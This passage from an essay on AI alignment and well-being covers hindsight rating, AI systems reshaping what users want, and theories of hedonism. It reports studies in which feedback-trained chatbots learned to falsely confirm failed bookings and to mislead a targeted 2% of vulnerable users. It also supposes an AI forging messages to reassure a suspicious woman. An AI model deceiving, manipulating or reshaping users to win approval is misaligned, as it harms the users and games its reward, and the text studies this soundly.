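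### Rating advice after seeing what happens

Researchers have tested a much smaller version of the first step. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the fact that in ordinary RLHF, people usually rate an answer before they know what will come of it. The rating therefore depends on what they expect, and the answer itself can change what they expect. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS, a language model predicts what the user would do after the conversation and how it would turn out, and the rater sees this before judging. The two kinds of rating estimate different things:

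Foresight value = expected utility, given what the user believes after the conversation

Hindsight value = expected utility, given what the simulator predicts without seeing the conversation

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none on sale has it. Her utility is −1 if she buys one anyway and 0 if she buys nothing. A chatbot that falsely recommends television A might leave her 90% sure of a purchase worth 1, so the recommendation's foresight value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. An honest chatbot would lead her to buy nothing, which is worth 0, so training on foresight rewards the lie. The simulator has the list of features, so in hindsight the lie is worth −1, less than the 0 for honesty. The simulator may make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them by being persuasive, because its statements aren't part of the simulator's input.

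Liang and colleagues tried this on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger language model replaced the human raters and also simulated the outcomes, supplying 11,000 comparisons for each task. When it rated conversations immediately, the chatbots' satisfaction ratings rose during training while users' real utility fell. In the shopping task, utility ended below zero, so the simulated customers would have been better off buying nothing.

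The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. They measured utility as in the example, except that a suitable purchase scored less than 1 if a cheaper suitable product was available.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the choice (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
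| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that, before they learned the outcome, people were about equally pleased with a chatbot that misled them and one that helped them. A developer therefore could not have used such ratings to decide which to release, however many were collected. Training on hindsight also seems to have made the model somewhat more truthful outside the shopping task. Its average score on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43.

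The experiment was a favourable test of hindsight. The researchers told participants what they needed, so nobody could be wrong about their own aims, and a list of features determined whether those needs were met. Like the man with the petrol, the participants lacked a fact about the means to a fixed end. The training ratings came from a model, not people. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes that unfold over many stages will need more elaborate simulation, and the outcomes of advice about a career or a marriage surely do.

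### When the facts are already in

Some of the harm chatbots do probably comes from users lacking relevant facts. People who read flattering advice about a quarrel thought it was as objective as critical advice. They might have rated it lower if they had seen a simulated friend waiting for an apology. The people who preferred a flattering AI had tried the alternatives only briefly. A researcher could tell half of such a group how three weeks of flattery affects people, and see how many still choose it.

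In other cases, more information seems less likely to help. Some people in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial grew more eager to keep talking to an AI even as they enjoyed it less, and they already knew what the conversations were like. Hindsight also distorts judgment. The colonoscopy patients had been through the whole procedure, yet their later judgments of it were almost unrelated to how long it had lasted. When two answers share a loss, like the two recipes that both replaced a phone call, showing raters the loss would lower their opinion of both equally.

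Waiting longer to ask for a user's verdict helps with slow effects, but it adds another uncertainty. After a year with an AI companion, a user knows far more about it than she did on the first day, but she may also want different things. If she then says she is glad she started, we can't tell from her answer whether she has learned something or her preferences have changed.

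## What should an AI do when it can change what people want?

An AI system can satisfy a person's preferences by changing the world or by changing the preferences themselves, which is sometimes easier. Suppose Iris spends her evenings reading, which she values at 10, when she could scroll through short videos, which she values at 4. An AI that decides what appears on her phone could leave her alone, and she would read. Or it could change her preferences so that she values scrolling at 12 and reading at 2, and she would scroll.

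| | By her original values | By the values she holds at the time | By the changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone, and she reads | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Change her, and she scrolls | 4 | 12 | 12 |

The change leaves Iris 6 units an evening worse off by her original values, but 2 units better off by the values she holds at the time. A system that learns from how satisfied she is each evening will therefore score higher if it changes her. Nobody has to program it to do so, because its actions affect her tastes and training strengthens whatever actions raise the score. Iris would end up with something like an adaptive preference, except that the AI would have adapted her tastes for her.

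The system's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. If Iris has to scroll for five evenings, worth only 4 each, before her tastes change, then changing her yields 5 × 4 + 9 × 12 = 128 over two weeks, less than the 140 from leaving her alone. Over thirty evenings, changing her yields 320 and leaving her alone yields 300. So the system would leave her alone if it planned two weeks ahead, but change her if it planned thirty evenings ahead.

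### A model of changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapt the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to this problem. In the assistance games described earlier, θ represented what the human wants and stayed fixed. Here θ is the person's current cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it:

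P(next state, next θ | current state, current θ, action)

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same evening can be worth 4 to one version of Iris and 12 to another. If one way of acting is best by every reward function a person could come to have, the AI should act that way. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide whose evaluations count. Iris's situation is ambiguous because Iris the reader would want the AI to leave her alone, while Iris the scroller would want it to change her.

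Most people will side with the reader, but the numbers alone don't justify that choice. A patient recovering from a knee operation might value resting at 10 and exercising at 4, and an AI could turn them into someone who values exercising at 12 and resting at 2. The table would be identical, yet most people would welcome this change. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by attaching different stories to one of their own examples, and conclude that the formal structure alone is sometimes not enough to determine the right answer.

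They also prove that the thirty-evening result extends to a simple class of cases with two reward functions, where the change can't be reversed. In these cases, a system that maximises satisfaction as people experience it will change what they want if the long-run average reward is higher after the change and the system plans far enough ahead. A system that looks only one step ahead, however, will choose clickbait, which raises engagement today but erodes trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

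### Eight possible targets

Carroll and colleagues compare eight things an AI could maximise when preferences change. The third column applies each to Iris over thirty evenings.

| Target | Whose evaluations count | Iris | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Change her | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The last self, judging the whole period | Change her | Ignores every earlier objection |
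| Initial reward | The first self | Leave her alone | Locks in whatever values came first |
| Natural-shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the AI | Leave her alone | Gives up on helping her values improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, but the AI must not alter how her values develop | Leave her alone | May forbid nearly everything |
| Myopic reward | The present self, with no thought for later | Leave her alone | Falls for clickbait and plans badly |
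| Privileged reward | One self that somebody picks as correct | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, each with a veto | Leave her alone | Often permits only inaction |

Several of these resemble existing methods. Recommender systems that maximise clicks as they happen optimise something like real-time reward. RLHF is closer to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward that gives priority to the extrapolated self's preferences.

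Five of the eight leave Iris alone, but they look good partly because she began as a reader. If she had begun as a scroller, an AI that maximised initial reward would have kept her scrolling and pulled her back if she drifted towards books. Initial reward doesn't reliably protect the values it starts from. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He will become one only if his assistant encourages him, and he will then hate it. An AI that scores everything by his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, although each step scores −10 by the values he then holds. Natural-shifts reward has the same result, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition.

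ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The AI may follow a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among such policies, it picks one that no other policy could improve on for some selves without being worse for others. This blocks the changes to Iris and to the knee patient, whose original self rates exercise at 4 and rest at 10. Even selves who will never exist have a veto. A student might welcome tutoring both now and afterwards, but the AI could not offer it if some other policy would have made her a cynic who thinks education worthless.

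In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that the rule would often recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues largely accept this, and reply that if no action is unambiguously good, perhaps nobody should build the system. But inaction isn't always well defined. A video service, for example, has to list its videos in some order, and any order will influence somebody.

The comparison assumes that the AI knows exactly what each self wants and how its actions would change those wants. Even with that knowledge, every target either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious.

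### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a real training process would find such strategies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. The users gave each conversation something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the cycle.

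Within a few rounds, the model learned to deceive users or encourage bad decisions wherever that earned approval. In the travel setting, users disliked hearing that the booking tool had failed, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

The researchers then made only 2% of users in the personal-problems setting likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and misled them, while treating the other 98% properly. A random check of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users.

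The remedies worked poorly. In the personal-problems setting, harmful behaviour fell only slightly even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. In the travel setting, using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, and adding safety data sometimes improved them without fixing the behaviour.

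The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the 2% result needs only a few real people to rate as the simulated users did. A bigger difference from Iris is that the model didn't change what anyone valued. It exploited flaws in how users gave ratings, which Williams and colleagues call "feedback gaming" and distinguish from deeper, more lasting changes to people's preferences. They tried rewarding the model over as many as ten steps of conversation, but training became unstable. Nobody has yet shown a language model learning, over months, to give people tastes that are easier to satisfy.

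Experiments with real users have found milder gaming. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant partly on a prediction of whether users would react with a heart. Hearts rose by 9.7% when this prediction had a weight of 0.1 and by 28% when it had a weight of 0.3, but at the higher weight the model's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Users often send a heart as they leave, and when the researchers optimised too hard, the model began signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chat product, also found that thumbs-up cluster around goodbyes and compliments. The product's developers do not train directly on predicted approval and use it only as an extra score when choosing among candidate responses.

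*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. However, using a standard reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses made responses with this potential neither more nor less likely to be chosen.

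These data can't show that the AI caused anything, and people who rate conversations may not be typical. Still, approval was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. It was above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People object to influence when they notice it, and those who have adopted a false belief usually haven't noticed.

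Testing a model before release may not catch the problem either. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios and ranked them by how often they manipulated. The rankings in different environments had an average correlation of only 0.055, so a model that behaves well in one environment, such as a negotiation, may still be among the most manipulative in another.

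### Choosing for a later self

People faced a version of Iris's problem long before AI. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as whether to have a child. Paul thinks people can't know what being a parent is like until they become one, and becoming one can also change what they care about most. The usual advice to imagine each outcome and choose the one you prefer fails here, because you can't properly imagine one of the outcomes and don't know whether your present or later preferences should decide. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover the new life and the person you would become.

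An AI with data on millions of parents might predict quite accurately whether someone would be glad to have had a child. On Paul's view, this prediction would not settle whether to have one, because a choice based on other people's experiences would not be authentically the person's own. Nor would the prediction entitle the AI to bring about the change without being asked.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) thinks a person can calculate what to choose even when the choice will change their values. He treats the person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to make a joint decision, and takes a weighted average of their utilities. One of his characters, Aneri, is choosing between conservation work, which suits her present values, and joining the police, which would suit her slightly better once the job had taught her to value conformity. Her decision depends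 on how much weight she gives to the self she would become in the police.

In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a short account of the same view, the present self decides for the whole group of selves but may give its own values somewhat more weight. It may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is.

In Iris's case, if her later self gets weight w and her present self gets 1 − w, changing her is worth 4(1 − w) + 12w and leaving her alone is worth 10. Changing her is therefore worth more only if w is above 0.75. This assumes that both selves' numbers are on the same scale, which raises again the problem of comparing Ana with Ben. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem.

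Even with a common scale, the method is a poor guide for an AI. If the AI could make Iris value scrolling at 100, the change would score higher at any weight on her later self above 0.0625. Aneri need not worry much about this, because someone choosing a career can't redesign themselves at will. But a system that can try many influences on many people can search for the later selves that are easiest to please, and a weighted average would reward it for finding them.

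### Which changes are legitimate?

An AI should respect and perhaps encourage some changes in what people want, but there are others it shouldn't cause. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies how people's moral judgements shift over time, concludes that designers need to know what caused a shift before they can respond to it properly. Later answers should count for more if the person has thought harder, but training should treat mere fluctuation as noise.

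One test of legitimacy is whether the person wanted the change beforehand. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it a little less, and he knows that spending time with his friend Gail would help. An AI that encouraged him to see Gail would be serving a preference he already has about his preferences. Iris never asked for such a change. The test is good where it applies, but it rules out valuable changes that nobody thought to ask for, and Paul argues that people can't properly assess some changes in advance.

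Asking afterwards is worse, because once Iris is scrolling, she will say she is glad. Asking afterwards can also count against every option. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would regret having written it, but she would also regret not writing it.

A third approach looks at the method of influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and separately measures whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. Separating the two seems right, since an honest argument can change someone's mind and a manipulative one can fail. But the order of the videos in Iris's feed changes her, and no single video needs to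 contain a lie or put pressure on her.

Kanwal and Tran combine several such ideas. They think AI will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should set limits on the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their AI tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

1. *Inner coherence.* It must not create too much conflict between someone's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
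2. *Reflective endorsement.* The person should not look back on the whole course of events with too much regret.
3. *Bounded influence.* The person's preferences must not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
4. *Epistemic integrity.* The AI must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
5. *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the AI is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

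Iris's case shows how much depends on the third. If her preferences were changed thoroughly enough, her wants and values would both favour scrolling. She would look back without regret, and the videos would not need to contain any falsehoods. A system confident about her preferences would have little reason to keep her options open. Only the limit on influence would clearly rule out this change, but it would also stop the AI from helping the knee patient.

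The formula for this limit has problems too. At each moment it compares the average preferences expected under the AI with those expected under the baseline. It caps the gap between them, and also caps the total of the gaps over time:

d(average θ with the AI, average θ under the baseline), added up over every period, must be at most B

If an AI makes a political moderate equally likely to become an extremist of the left or of the right, the person's expected position on a left–right scale doesn't change, so the measured influence is zero. Measuring the gap for each possible outcome before averaging would fix this. A second problem is that adding up the gaps over time makes lasting changes use more of the budget than passing ones, so a useful lesson that someone remembers for life will eventually exceed any fixed budget B. Fixing that would require a way to tell good lasting changes from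 bad ones, which the limit was meant to make unnecessary.

Kanwal and Tran present the scheme as a sketch, leaving open the distance measure d, the tolerances and the baseline, which in education might be a human tutor. They also say that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person's existing path reflects addiction or discrimination, since the AI might then have to intervene to protect the person's agency. Someone therefore has to judge which paths are bad before applying the formula.

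Without settling all this, a developer could adopt the more modest rule that the system gets no credit for satisfaction it produced by changing people who hadn't asked to change. The developer would score Iris's evenings by the values she would have had without the AI, which could be estimated from similar people who don't use it. Giang could still ask for help in becoming less serious. The AI would not covertly reshape what the knee patient wants, but it could explain, as a physiotherapist does, why the exercises are worth the trouble. The rule wouldn't protect Derek, who would want to be a poet with or without the AI. To spare him, the AI would have to tell him that he is likely to hate being a poet, and then leave the choice to him.

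## Should an AI aim at how people feel?

An AI that tries to satisfy preferences needs some way to handle preferences that are mistaken or that it has itself produced. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only suffering is bad in itself, so it offers a target that doesn't depend on preferences. Pleasure here includes the enjoyment of solving a problem as well as that of a hot bath. A hedonist would compare Iris's evenings by how much she enjoys reading and how much she enjoys scrolling. If an AI changed her so that she enjoyed scrolling more than she had ever enjoyed books, a hedonist would have to call that an improvement, other things being equal.

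### The case for hedonism

Suffering seems bad whatever anyone prefers. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, imagines a pig whose overriding desire is to be tortured. The pig gets no pleasure from the torture, and the agony strengthens its desire. The simple preference-satisfaction theory implies that the torture is good for the pig, whereas hedonism implies that it is terrible, which seems right. Heathwood's version of the desire theory could exclude this desire because nothing about the torture appeals to the pig, but that version relies on something close to feeling.

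Hedonism also handles several cases that are problems for the preference-satisfaction theory. It implies that Parfit gains nothing when a stranger recovers without Parfit knowing, and that the addict gains nothing from an injection that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. It also implies that if Maria gives up surgery and is less happy as a result, she has made a real sacrifice, however firmly she prefers to give it up.

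A rare condition called pain asymbolia complicates the argument from suffering. People who have it feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Tomasik doubts that such pain is very bad and concludes that an implicit wish for the pain to stop is part of what makes pain bad. A hedonist can answer that the unpleasantness is bad, not the bare sensation. But it is hard to say what unpleasantness would be without a wish for it to end, so hedonism may depend on preferences more than it seems to.

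Its other main attraction is a common measure. Ana's and Ben's choices provided no shared zero or unit for comparing how much each would gain from a favour. *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) argues that feelings have a natural zero, the state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, just as water can feel neither hot nor cold. A shared unit is harder to establish. The paper's best evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies in which an observer estimated the pain of 53 patients every minute. The average of the observer's estimates for the worst and last moments correlated 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings.

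If each patient had used the rating scale in their own way, the observer could hardly have predicted their ratings so well. But the observer had to rely on outward signs, and a patient who groans loudly and gives high ratings may feel no more pain than a stoical one. The result still supports rough comparisons between people, which their choices alone cannot support.

### Adding up feelings over time

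Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish an outcome's experienced utility, which is how it feels, from its decision utility, which is its weight in people's choices. Experienced utility is close to what Bentham meant by "utility". They give the example of a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. The left one gives him a painful shock, but he has forgotten it by the next morning, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

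The theory starts from instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. The economist Francis Edgeworth imagined in 1881 a machine that would continually record this as a curve, and took the area under the curve to be the quantity of happiness. In modern notation:

Total experienced utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the person's rating of the moment t, and v converts ratings into amounts that can be added, with a neutral moment counting as 0. The rule follows from three conditions: adding a neutral period to an experience doesn't change its total, improving any moment never lowers the total, and replacing one part of an experience with a better part makes the whole better. These conditions don't determine v, so a minute of pain at 8 could be as bad as two minutes at 4 or as bad as ten minutes at 4.

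Under the rule, an hour of pleasure followed by many hours of mild discomfort can have a negative total, even if the person remembers mainly the pleasure. The 1997 paper suggests that this kind of memory may help explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction. The order of the moments makes no difference, so a life that gets steadily better has the same total as one with the same feelings in reverse order.

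Many people would prefer the improving life. A defender of the rule can reply that hope and disappointment are themselves feelings, so two real lives that ran in opposite directions would not contain the same moments. Similarly, a strenuous walk is less welcome after a morning of tennis, but the defender can say that the afternoon's ratings already reflect the tiredness. This reply works only if the ratings capture everything relevant, and *Back to Kahneman* argues that few real episodes may meet that condition. Kahneman wrote in *Objective Happiness* (1999) that a purely hedonic concept of instant utility would not be adequate. The 1997 paper does not endorse hedonism either, and proposes the rule only for cases where somebody has already judged that feelings are the right standard.

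### The cold-water experiment

A rule for adding up feelings makes it possible to check whether people choose what feels best. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students did the short trial first. The researchers then told the students there would be a third trial and let each one choose which of the first two to repeat.

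The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose to repeat it. They apparently judged each trial by its worst and last moments, as the colonoscopy patients did. Suppose a student's pain stays at 8 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 4.

| | Total pain (level × seconds) | Average of worst and last moments |
|---|---|---|
| Short trial | 480 | 8 |
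| Long trial | 660 | 6 |

The students had recorded their pain on a meter throughout, and the records fit this explanation. Of the 21 whose pain clearly fell in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who noticed little or no relief. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the meter, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

Students who could not tell the trials apart would have chosen the long one about half the time, and the actual share was moderately higher. But anyone trying to minimise pain would never choose the long trial, and most of the students knew that it had lasted longer. They were also better informed than most people are when they choose, because they had just experienced both options. Showing people how things turn out, which worked for the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment, would not have helped these students.

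The students may not have made a mistake, since a person might accept some extra pain for a better memory. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people differ widely in how willing they are to make this trade. Kahneman and Fredrickson's team, however, thought their students had simply erred. None of the students mentioned any advantage of the long trial, and the researchers doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water. In related studies, people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always picked the one with less pain.

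That makes a good case that people were mistaken, at least about half a minute of cold water. It doesn't prove hedonism, since someone who thinks many things besides pleasure are good for people can also think it foolish to suffer for nothing. The experiment also tested only brief discomfort that people sat through passively, so it is weak evidence about how they judge a job or a marriage.

Doctors have since used the same effect on patients. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman ran a trial with 682 people having colonoscopies. For a randomly chosen half, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and those patients later rated the whole procedure as less bad. The researchers hoped this would make people more willing to come back for another examination, which could spare them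 much worse suffering from an undetected cancer. But the doctors did not tell the patients. Few people would agree beforehand to extra pain just to improve a memory, although most who had tried both versions would probably choose the longer one again.

An AI that learned from the students' choices would give them the longer trial, while one that minimised their total pain would end the trial after a minute. The students might then complain that it had picked the worse trial.

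### Two formulas for one deceived woman

Oesterheld has written down both targets as formulas, in a way that shows exactly where they differ. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, published in 2015, he imagines a world that consists only of cells changing state according to fixed rules. Nothing in it carries the label "person" or "preference", so the theory has to find both in the physical facts. It assigns a being's welfare as follows:

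U = Σ P(u | a) · u(h)

In this formula, a is the being at a given moment, h is the actual history of the world, and the sum runs over every possible utility function u. P(u | a) is the probability that u describes what the being wants. Bayes' theorem gives this probability, which is higher if the being is well suited to promoting u and if u is simple to describe. These assumptions rule out an anti-rational Clara, but the theorist has to supply them. Oesterheld leaves open how to put different people's utilities on a common scale.

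*Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, from 2018, changes one term:

H = Σ P(u | a) · E[u(h) | a]

Instead of the utility of what actually happens, it uses the utility one would expect from the information stored in the being's brain.

Suppose Helen wants only a faithful partner, so u is 1 if he is faithful and 0 if he isn't. Her evidence supports a 95% probability that he is faithful, and she is 95% confident that he is. In fact, he is deceiving her. The first formula gives 0, because her wish has not come true. The second gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

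| | Partner faithful | Partner deceiving her |
|---|---|---|
| Her evidence supports 95% | U = 1, H = 0.95 | U = 0, H = 0.95 |
| Her evidence supports 5% | U = 1, H = 0.05 | U = 0, H = 0.05 |

U depends only on what the partner does, and H only on what Helen has reason to believe. Someone who thinks the affair harms her even if she never finds out will prefer U, while someone who thinks an unfounded suspicion can ruin a good marriage will see some truth in H.

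The second formula does not measure how sure Helen feels. Oesterheld gives the example of Bob, who knows from accident figures that his chance of dying in a car crash next year is 0.01%. Bob thinks he is an unusually good driver and would put it at 0.0001%, so he is happier than the formula implies. Likewise, if Helen had seen hotel receipts and refused to think about them, her score would fall while she stayed cheerful. The formula also gives an old belief as much weight as a new one, although news of a lottery win is more exciting than money the winner is used to having. Oesterheld suggests counting recent changes in belief, or only the beliefs a person is currently thinking about.

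A larger difficulty is that H still depends on preferences. It formalises attitudinal hedonism, the view that happiness is believing that one's preferences are satisfied. Tomasik's pig wants to be tortured and knows that it is being tortured, so its H would be high. Because H gives this result, the best argument for hedonism does not support it. Oesterheld presents H only as a first step towards a better definition.

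### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a more complete deception than Helen's. In his 1974 thought experiment, a machine can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank, believing it is all real. If pleasure is the only thing that is good for you, you should plug in. Most people say they wouldn't. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the question to 79 students, and 66 (84%) chose reality.

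For decades, philosophers widely regarded people's refusal to enter the experience machine as a decisive objection to hedonism. But people may refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with their own good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had not accepted the terms of the thought experiment, for instance because they worried that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to family.

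They may also have preferred whatever they already had, which psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the question. His participants imagined learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco, half did. The prison result shows little, since anyone might avoid prison, but the Monaco result is hard to explain if contact with reality matters a great deal to people. De Brigard restates the argument in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adding that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

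However, wanting to stay put is not always a bias. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships, which may be sensible. The reversed question also creates a status quo bias in favour of the machine.

Weijers therefore described a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. About 55% of participants said the machine would be best for Boris. Status quo bias accounts for only part of the rise from 16% to 55%, because the question was now also about somebody else. In an earlier version of the study, which separated these two effects, 48% recommended the machine when Boris had always lived in reality, and 60% did when he had divided his life equally. This 12-percentage-point difference is the best estimate of the status quo effect, but it narrowly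 missed statistical significance.

Rowland (2017) objected in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris's life in the machine would be much more pleasant than his real one, so people who choose the machine for him may value reality, but less than a great deal of extra pleasure. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 participants said that Boris should choose the real one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this result is badly flawed because participants could not answer that the lives were equally good. Leaving out that option was a poor design choice, but Rowland also asked participants to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference which life Boris had.

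A hedonist has a better reply, which is that choosing reality loses no pleasure when both lives are equally pleasant, so even someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should pick the real life in case it isn't. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, and Weijers's shows that many would give up reality for enough pleasure. Neither supports the old view that nobody sensible would plug in. Together they suggest that most people think pleasure matters a lot but isn't all that matters.

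### What a powerful optimiser would do

For most of history, the disagreement made little practical difference. The usual ways to make people feel better are health, friends, music and work they like, and these are good for people according to nearly every theory of well-being. A powerful AI would have other ways to make people feel better and would look for the easiest.

Suppose Helen has become suspicious, and her evidence supports only a 5% chance that her partner is faithful. An AI could spend months helping the couple repair their marriage, or an afternoon forging messages that explain the evidence away. If both raise H from 0.05 to 0.95, an AI that maximises H will forge the messages. An AI that maximises U gains nothing by forging them, though it might try to change Helen so that she no longer cares about fidelity.

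Oesterheld's formula has a partial safeguard because it counts what Helen's memories support, and a reassuring message would support very little in a world full of machines that forge such messages. An AI that maximised how sure she felt would lack this safeguard. So would an AI that maximised raw pleasure, which could ignore her beliefs and act on her brain with drugs or electrodes.

Suppose a given amount of resources can support either one person living an ordinary life with an average pleasure of 5, or ten people in tanks with an average of 9. Total pleasure is 5 in the first case and 90 in the second. A hedonist who cares about the total also has no reason to prefer a person's pleasure to an equal amount in some simpler mind built to feel nothing else, so the tanks need not contain people. Some philosophers call matter arranged in this way "hedonium". Most people would regard it as a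 catastrophe if a system produced hedonium on a large scale, even though the system would have produced exactly what hedonism says is good, without misunderstanding its goal or cheating on its measurements.

Hedonists can accept the conclusion and say that the horror is another case of attachment to the status quo. On this view, if the people in the tanks really are blissful, they have nothing to complain about. The reply is consistent, but an AI that acted on it would stake everyone's future on a contested theory, perhaps irreversibly.

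A more cautious reply is that deception usually fails eventually, and the total has to include Helen's misery if she finds out. That is a good reason for a person not to lie to her, but a weaker one for an AI that could keep her from ever finding out, so it would protect her less as the AI became more capable.

Hedonists could also favour pleasures that don't give people false beliefs about the world. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that improves how people feel, the share of participants who would accept rose from 29% to 53%. Such a pill wouldn't mislead anyone about whether they had friends, but it could make someone cheerful at a funeral, and nearly half of the participants still said no.

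### Tomasik's hybrid

Tomasik describes a decision as an election in the brain, in which some groups of neurons push for one action and others for another. If 55% of the votes favour staying up to answer a comment and 45% favour sleep, the person stays up, but the preference is weak. Taking a hand out of scalding water wins by a landslide. His hybrid view also counts the losing votes and gives extra weight to the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and suffering.

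Aiming at feelings handles minds whose behaviour doesn't match what they feel. Tomasik imagines an artificial mind in which a fault reverses the signal between the part that feels and the part that acts, so that it seeks out what hurts it. Its choices suggest that it wants to suffer. Tomasik calls this a rigged election and would go by the original signal from the part that feels.

The same move can override people who have nothing wrong with them. Suppose 40 units of a woman's brain activity count in favour of entering the experience machine, all from the parts that respond to pleasure, and 60 count against it because she values her real life. If all units count equally, she stays out. If the pleasure-related units count double, plugging in wins by 80 to 60. Tomasik recognises this danger, which he calls neural authoritarianism. In his example, a person refuses a kick in the knee in return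 for a trip to an amusement park, although the balance of their neural activity favours the trade. Tomasik would not allow anyone to kick them. An outsider's reading of the neurons may be less accurate than the person's own judgement, and the power to overrule people invites abuse.

These are good reasons, but they amount to letting the person's decision stand regardless of the count, so the hybrid settles few of the hard cases by itself. Tomasik eventually leaned towards a version of the preference view based on idealised preferences.

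### What could an AI measure?

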